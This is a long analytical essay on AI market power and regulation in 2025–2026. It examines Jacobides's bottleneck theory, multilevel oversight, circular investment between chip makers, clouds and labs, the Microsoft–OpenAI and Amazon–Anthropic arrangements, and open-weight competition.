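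Good evidence shows that Big Tech lobbies heavily, but the evidence of what the lobbying achieves is weaker. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. That spending covered far more than AI. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counted 249 cases that fitted patterns of industry influence in 100 articles about AI policy between 2023 and 2025. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation. The articles came from the weeks around major summits and EU negotiations, when lobbying is most visible, and the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

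Jacobides and his co-authors name three ways regulation fails. Regulatory drift usually means that rules stay the same while the thing they govern changes. For instance, a rule for software that answers questions may not cover software that also makes purchases. In litigation-led rule-making, courts settle policy one dispute at a time, as in the lawsuits over training models on copyrighted work. This is slow and favours companies that can afford years of legal fees. Both failures make the third, ecosystem lock-in, more likely, because customers keep building around a supplier while the rules remain unsettled.

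### Three levels of oversight

The paper proposes overseeing models, their deployment and the whole system separately, with experts from each sector involved. One check is not enough for an AI service that summarises patients' records for hospital doctors, for example. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) traces a medical AI system from data collection and training, through adaptation with local data, to clinical use and monitoring. A different organisation may control each stage. The three levels of oversight could apply to the hospital service as follows.

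| Level | What the overseer checks | Possible overseer | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the foundation model invents facts or reveals personal data in general tests | A national AI authority | Every buyer has to test the same model, and few have the skill |
| Deployment | Whether summaries are accurate for this hospital's patients, and whether a doctor reviews them | The medical regulator | A model that does well on average fails children or people with rare conditions |
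| System | How many hospitals rely on the same model and cloud, and how quickly they could move | The competition authority and the health ministry | One fault, price rise or withdrawal affects many hospitals at once |

Suppose the lab updates its model, and the new version does better in general tests but leaves out children's allergies more often. A check at the hospital could catch this. The hospital wants the old version back, but the lab has withdrawn it, and a different supplier would have to rebuild the connection to the patient records. Forty other hospitals have the same problem. The medical regulator can tell them to stop using the service, but that does not give them a replacement. Someone responsible for the whole system could have required the supplier to keep old versions running for a year and to let hospitals move their set-up in a standard format.

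Jacobides's concern about Big Tech is mostly about the system level. A government could approve every model and every hospital's use of it, and all the hospitals could still come to depend on one cloud provider. Jacobides and his co-authors describe regulation as "deliberate market design" as well as a way to reduce risk, and that design would mostly happen at the system level.

Regulators with separate remits can each do their job and still miss the overall problem, a weakness Jacobides had identified in Britain a year earlier. The scheme's three levels across a dozen sectors would create many more boundaries between remits, so it needs somebody with the power to coordinate the regulators.

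### Whether regulation protects the large firms

More oversight could also strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. Suppose ten countries each write their own rules, and compliance costs an AI company $5 million a year in each. The $50 million total is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that makes $100 billion, but half for one that makes $100 million. The smaller company may stay out of most of those countries, leaving them to the larger one.

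Jacobides's own research gives this objection some support. In the IoD workshops, people from regulated professions worried much less about new competitors than people from unregulated ones. London Business School's *Is generative AI worth the hype?* reports his quip that AI should perhaps have "obliterated" lawyers, but that rules they designed themselves protect them. The 2024 study advises companies to make full use of such protection, but warns policymakers that incumbents may exploit it.

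This protection can also work against Big Tech. If only a licensed lawyer may give certain advice, Microsoft and Google have to sell tools to law firms and can't easily replace them. Clients may pay more, but the technology companies don't get the whole market. Regulation is therefore more likely to entrench Big Tech when it raises the cost of making AI than when it restricts who may sell services built with it.

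Large AI companies don't always welcome regulation. The technology industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that eight Democratic members of Congress also objected to the bill, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it under immense pressure. The industry's opposition counts against the simplest version of the objection, that big companies welcome any rule their smaller rivals can't afford. They may still welcome some rules, especially ones they helped to write.

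Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), offer a rival explanation of why the rules differ between countries. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to compete with one another, and companies try to turn that competition to their advantage. Both face a trade-off when rules differ, because companies can move activities to the most lenient country (regulatory arbitrage) but must also pay to comply with many sets of rules (fragmentation). Lancieri and his co-authors think this may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, although high stakes and conflicting interests will push others towards isolation.

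Jacobides and his co-authors hold Big Tech's lobbying partly responsible for fragmentation. But a company that sells the same model everywhere would usually prefer one lenient set of rules to many different ones, so it has reason to lobby for common rules. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth puts more of the responsibility on governments. He describes export controls and bans on foreign platforms as states' response to the power of the few firms that control AI's critical inputs. On this view, Big Tech's power causes fragmentation even when the companies lobby against it. Jacobides's account is most convincing where lobbying delays or weakens a common rule and leaves each country to write its own.

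The European Union shows that governments can both control AI and promote competition. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends moderate state control under the EU's AI Act and stronger competition enforcement, including through the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms. It argues that the EU and its partners benefit from AI mainly as an input to the rest of the economy, which is close to Jacobides's idea of an adopter's interest. Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the work, but its call for tougher competition enforcement suggests that they did not dictate its conclusions.

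### The United States and Britain in late 2026

The United States is the clearest supplier state outside China, but its politics did not center on helping its suppliers. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, mostly regulating individual models. A government that only wanted influence through exports would have little reason to consider this. The division into suppliers and adopters leaves out a separate motive, fear of the technology. None of the proposals had become law, and none would override stronger state laws, so companies would still face different rules across the country.

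Britain is a less clear case, because it mostly uses American models but is also home to Google DeepMind. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A country that can't dictate terms to the main suppliers has good reason to seek common principles, as Lancieri and his co-authors would expect. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so its members don't all have similar interests.

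Jacobides thinks an adopter state should worry about market power and lock-in, but neither is among the compact's four headings. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain is therefore unlikely to legislate soon for the single AI authority that Jacobides and Ma favoured in 2024.

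## 2026: investment, profit and the contest between cloud providers and AI labs

AI suppliers profit from their customers' dependence only when they charge more than their costs. In *AI's Innocence Lost*, a January 2026 article for the start-up news site Sifted, Jacobides argued that the industry was a long way from doing so. He called the boom "the biggest freemium product demo in history". A freemium company gives away a basic product and hopes that users will pay later. He thought the money committed to AI vastly exceeded the value anyone was getting from it, so AI companies would have to charge more.

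He expected some of the money to come from directing users' attention and choices. For example, a person who asks an assistant to find a hotel may look only at the two or three it suggests, so hotels would pay to be among them. Business customers would pay too, but cloud providers, model providers and integrators, the firms that fit AI into a company's systems, would fight over that money in what he calls "stack wars". He does not name a winner in his summary of the article. He also expected regulation to determine how power and profit are divided, as well as safety, a point he also made in his 2025 paper on AI rules.

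In February the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put the spending announced by the four biggest platform companies at $650 billion. In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s.

### Early winners and circular investment

In a GAEA Talks podcast interview, Jacobides suggested that the biggest winners so far were suppliers of chips, data centres and energy, rather than companies that build or deploy AI applications. London Business School's *AI is an ecosystem, not a technology, says Michael Jacobides* reports this view and his concern about the concentration of AI power.

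The evidence that infrastructure has won is strongest for chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 217% to $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024, according to annual report figures cited in *The Monopoly*, a chapter of KubeDojo's online history of AI. Large cloud providers accounted for more than half of data-centre revenue in the last quarter of that year. These figures don't show that Big Tech has won, because it was Nvidia's main customer and gains only if it can rent out the chips, or sell services that run on them, for more than they cost.

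Infrastructure suppliers also fund some of the demand for their own products. In his conversation with John Thornhill, reported by London Business School, Jacobides said there is an AI bubble and that circular investment between companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI will almost certainly trigger a correction.

A simplified example shows why such a loop can mislead investors. A chip maker puts $10 billion into a lab, and the lab spends it all on the maker's chips, which cost $3 billion to produce. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has exchanged the chips for a stake in the lab that it values at $10 billion. This is a good investment if the lab then finds paying customers, but otherwise the chip maker loses its next order and the value of its stake at the same time.

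Amazon's partnership with Anthropic began as a loop of this kind. Amazon invested $8 billion, and Anthropic was reportedly due to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic also agreed to train its largest models on Amazon's Trainium chips, which gave Amazon a prominent customer for hardware that competes with Nvidia's.

By 2026 Anthropic no longer had to get most of its money from Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, up from $787 million a year earlier. That quarter's revenue was more than Amazon had agreed to invest in Anthropic by the end of 2024.

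The partners are still financially tied. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, gives Anthropic's latest valuation as $965 billion, so 1% of the company was worth more on paper than the $8 billion Amazon originally invested. If Anthropic did badly, Amazon's stake would lose value and its cloud business could also lose a large customer. This supports Jacobides's worry about a correction, but revenue growth counts against the idea that the loop was creating demand out of nothing.

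Other evidence for a bubble has little bearing on these loops. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, describe a study of 170 years of financial journalism that puts the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. Journalism is a reasonable record of investors' mood, but those 170 years included few great bubbles on which to test the method. A crash in share prices also wouldn't settle who controls the bottleneck, since the companies with the most cash might come out of it stronger.

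### What Microsoft gave up, and what it kept

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was the most restrictive of the original partnerships, and the two companies loosened it in stages. KubeDojo traces the changes through their public statements. Several terms concern OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. A "stateless" API call is one the server handles without keeping any record of earlier requests.

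| Statement | Main terms |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure, its cloud, kept exclusive rights to the API, both until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and release some open-weight models. |
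| February 27, 2026 | The companies confirmed that stateless API calls would stay on Azure, even when they came from OpenAI's work with another company. OpenAI's own products would stay there too. |
| April 27, 2026 | OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and new products would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and runs through 2032. OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030. |

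The October change mostly affected OpenAI as a buyer of computing power, which it could now order elsewhere without first offering the business to Microsoft. Companies that wanted to use OpenAI's models through the API still had to go through Azure, as the February statement confirmed, so Microsoft kept control of an important route to OpenAI's customers.

In April Microsoft gave up most of that route as well. A bank that runs its systems on Amazon's cloud could now use OpenAI's models there without opening a Microsoft account. Releasing a model first on Azure gives Microsoft some advantage when the model is much better than the old one, but only until it reaches other clouds.

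Microsoft still profits from OpenAI because it remains a major shareholder and collects a share of revenue. When a bank pays for OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud instead of Microsoft's, Microsoft may still earn money from the sale. Microsoft's licence also lets it keep using OpenAI's technology in its own products, so OpenAI can't easily threaten to withdraw that technology.

The theory of bottlenecks attributes a firm's profit to how hard it is to replace now. Microsoft became much easier for OpenAI to replace in 2025 and 2026, but kept a claim on OpenAI's income that it had negotiated when OpenAI had fewer alternatives. A firm can therefore keep profiting from a bottleneck after it weakens, though Microsoft's revenue share expires in 2030. This supports Jacobides's view that Big Tech profits from generative AI, but is weaker support for the view that Big Tech can keep a successful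 lab captive.

### Votes and computing contracts at Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares. Its filings show that its largest cloud partners have little say in who runs the company, even though it depends on them as suppliers.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how Anthropic divides the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a holding company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes through a single share. The founders can give away most of their equity without losing those votes, and each has pledged to give away 80%. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days.

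The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the seven founders need the special share because their combined stake would otherwise give them only a limited voice. They reportedly own roughly equal amounts. The founders' majority may make the trust seem more secure than it is. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's and noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. According to the October filing, the trust's power has no end date but can change by amendment.

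Amazon's and Google's original shares carried no votes, so under this arrangement neither can appoint Anthropic's management or force it to sell itself. Owning part of Anthropic therefore doesn't give them control of it. They have influence because Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power to train and run its models.

The cost of that power is visible in Anthropic's accounts. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but the operating loss is a better guide to the business because most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into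 shares.

A lab that needs more computing power than it has reserved must pay the market price. It can get a lower price by signing a long contract, but then it owes the money even if demand falls short or a cheaper supplier appears. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, about $68 billion a year, covering them would take more than 13 years even if it spent money on nothing else. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast, but growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

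Anthropic has spread this dependence among several suppliers. Before the public filing, the investment firm InterCapital counted about $145 billion of disclosed contracts, covering Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPU chips and Nvidia chips in the Colossus data centres of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. SpaceX, which is not one of the big three cloud providers, therefore accounted for nearly a third of the total.

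That is stronger evidence of competition in computing power than *Contested Ground* could offer in 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) named Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Colossus 2 shows that a company outside the big three can build at the scale a leading lab needs, though very few have the money to try.

Either side can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion, a small part of the full price, so the contract creates little lock-in, which helps a buyer when computing power is plentiful. But SpaceX could also leave, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace a huge amount of capacity, which is a risk when computing power is scarce.

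Anthropic's founders can decide what the company does, though its suppliers affect what it can afford. No single cloud provider appears irreplaceable, but if all of them raised prices during a shortage, the founders' votes wouldn't protect Anthropic from the higher costs.

### AI labs move into applications

Jacobides usually places the bottleneck in infrastructure, but Narayanan and Kapur think it may form at the other end of the AI stack, in the products customers use every day.

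They begin by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform similarly, cost similar amounts to build and are easy to swap, since routing software can send the same request to any of them. In theory, even two or three firms with identical products will undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more request, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. None of them would then earn enough to recover what it spent on training.

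They have some historical support. Phone and internet companies greatly expanded capacity in the late 1990s, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of revenue as net profit. Cloud providers avoided this outcome, in their account, because they added services that customers couldn't easily move, charged fees for taking data out and signed customers to spending commitments. This supports Jacobides, since it suggests that cloud profits depend on lock-in as well as on the cost of data centres.

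They acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms. If Kshirsagar is right, Jacobides's prediction that regulation will divide the profits has good precedents, and competition won't necessarily make AI models cheap.

Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that AI companies with a 5% net margin would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of annual revenue to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years. This overstates the difficulty, because net margin is normally calculated after deducting depreciation on equipment, so a company with any net profit is already recovering part of its investment. Thin margins would still leave little reward for so much risk.

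Their main argument is that the labs know all this and are moving up the stack. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT rather than its API. Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its API in early 2026, but its programming product, Claude Code, was growing very fast. In June Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur consider perhaps the first major release designed to work like a colleague rather than a tool.

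An AI agent that handles a company's customer complaints for two years accumulates records of past cases, instructions from managers and informal knowledge of which exceptions the company allows. A rival model may be just as capable and cost half as much, but the company would have to rebuild all of that to switch. Its staff may also have forgotten how to do the work themselves. The company is therefore locked into the product even though the underlying model is replaceable.

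The labs have not yet proved that they can do this. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to create much of a market, and business customers often keep their important data in systems run by Salesforce, Workday or SAP. Before signing a contract, large buyers can also demand the right to move their data. Microsoft and Google can bundle their assistants with office software, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell theirs separately and often rent computing power from these rivals.

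Software companies are under pressure too. In April 2026 Jacobides's consultancy listed a Fortune article, *The 3 Forces Quietly Dismantling the Business Model That Made Enterprise Software Fabulously Profitable*, which followed a steep fall in software shares. It attributes the industry's high profits partly to lock-in, because customers find it painful to switch suppliers. If AI makes it easier to leave an old software supplier, the labs will be trying to recreate a kind of lock-in that their own technology has weakened, because an AI agent that can move a company's records out of Salesforce might one day also move them out of Claude.

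Narayanan and Kapur's forecast depends on the leading models remaining similar in capability. They consider it highly implausible that one lab will pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI. That assumption is risky by late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If one lab built such AI well before the others, its model could become the bottleneck, and cloud providers and application firms would have to accept its terms.

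### Cheaper models and open weights

For now, competition is making any given level of AI ability much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell by more than 99% in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

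This is good evidence that labs can't charge high prices for old abilities, but it doesn't show that they will earn less overall. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as customers found more uses for AI and paid for better models. A lab can earn a premium while it is ahead, but it has to keep spending to stay ahead.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit the premium. In late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Large Western companies were also releasing open-weight models. France's Mistral released Large 4 (The Next Web, October 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026), Ergo passed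 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

At illustrative prices of $10 a task for Opus and $1 for Ergo, 100 tasks would cost $1,000 with Opus, which completes 85, and $100 with Ergo, which completes 65. The customer would pay $900 more for 20 extra successes, or $45 each. Anthropic can charge more only to customers who value that difference. A bank repairing its payment system may find it worth the money, while a company that wants rough drafts of web pages may not.

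Amazon's release also fits the advice on complements in Jacobides's 2006 paper. Amazon rents out computing power, so a cheap model can bring it business even if it earns nothing from the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters is too large for an ordinary office computer, so most companies that want to use one will have to rent the machines. The release also strengthens Amazon's position against Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested.

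Open-weight models therefore weaken a bottleneck in models more than a bottleneck in the cloud. But they also make it easier to switch cloud providers, because a customer can run the same model in a cheaper data centre. Whether cloud providers keep their profits then depends on how scarce computing power remains and how much else customers have built on their provider's services.

Other observers also disagree about these possibilities. Narayanan and Kapur cite the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, who expect profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that put AI to use, with little left for the labs. Jacobides's position is close to theirs. Kshirsagar expects cloud providers and labs to lock in customers together, through alliances such as Amazon's with Anthropic. OpenAI has been free to sell through any cloud since April, which counts against the strongest version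 of that prediction, but Microsoft still receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, so the two companies have some common interest.

### A study of bottlenecks among AI's users

Jacobides's research in 2026 also looked at how bottlenecks move among the companies that use AI. *Generative AI and the Architecture of Knowledge Work*, the September study of 626 firms' websites, examines when AI's effects on particular tasks change which firms do which work. The researchers held a roundtable of executives before analyzing the websites, then conducted 33 interviews and two more roundtables with senior executives and company directors.

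The study's subtitle refers to "expertise bypass" and "shifting bottlenecks", which legal work can illustrate. A client who can draft a contract with AI may no longer pay a law firm to write it, but may still want a lawyer to check it and take responsibility for mistakes. As drafting becomes cheap, the lawyer's guarantee becomes the scarce service. A firm known for its judgment could gain, while one that charged mainly for junior lawyers' hours would lose.

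*The Three B's of AI Strategy*, which Jacobides's consultancy posted ten days later, makes the same general point. The same AI capability can undermine one firm and strengthen another, depending on how the tasks AI can perform connect to the firm's assets and on what customers will still pay for.

This work concerns the users of AI rather than its suppliers. It is relevant to how much profit a law firm or consultancy can keep, and therefore how much technology companies can take. It does not measure the bargaining power of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A law firm's bottleneck could move from drafting to judgment while the firm kept paying the same cloud provider.
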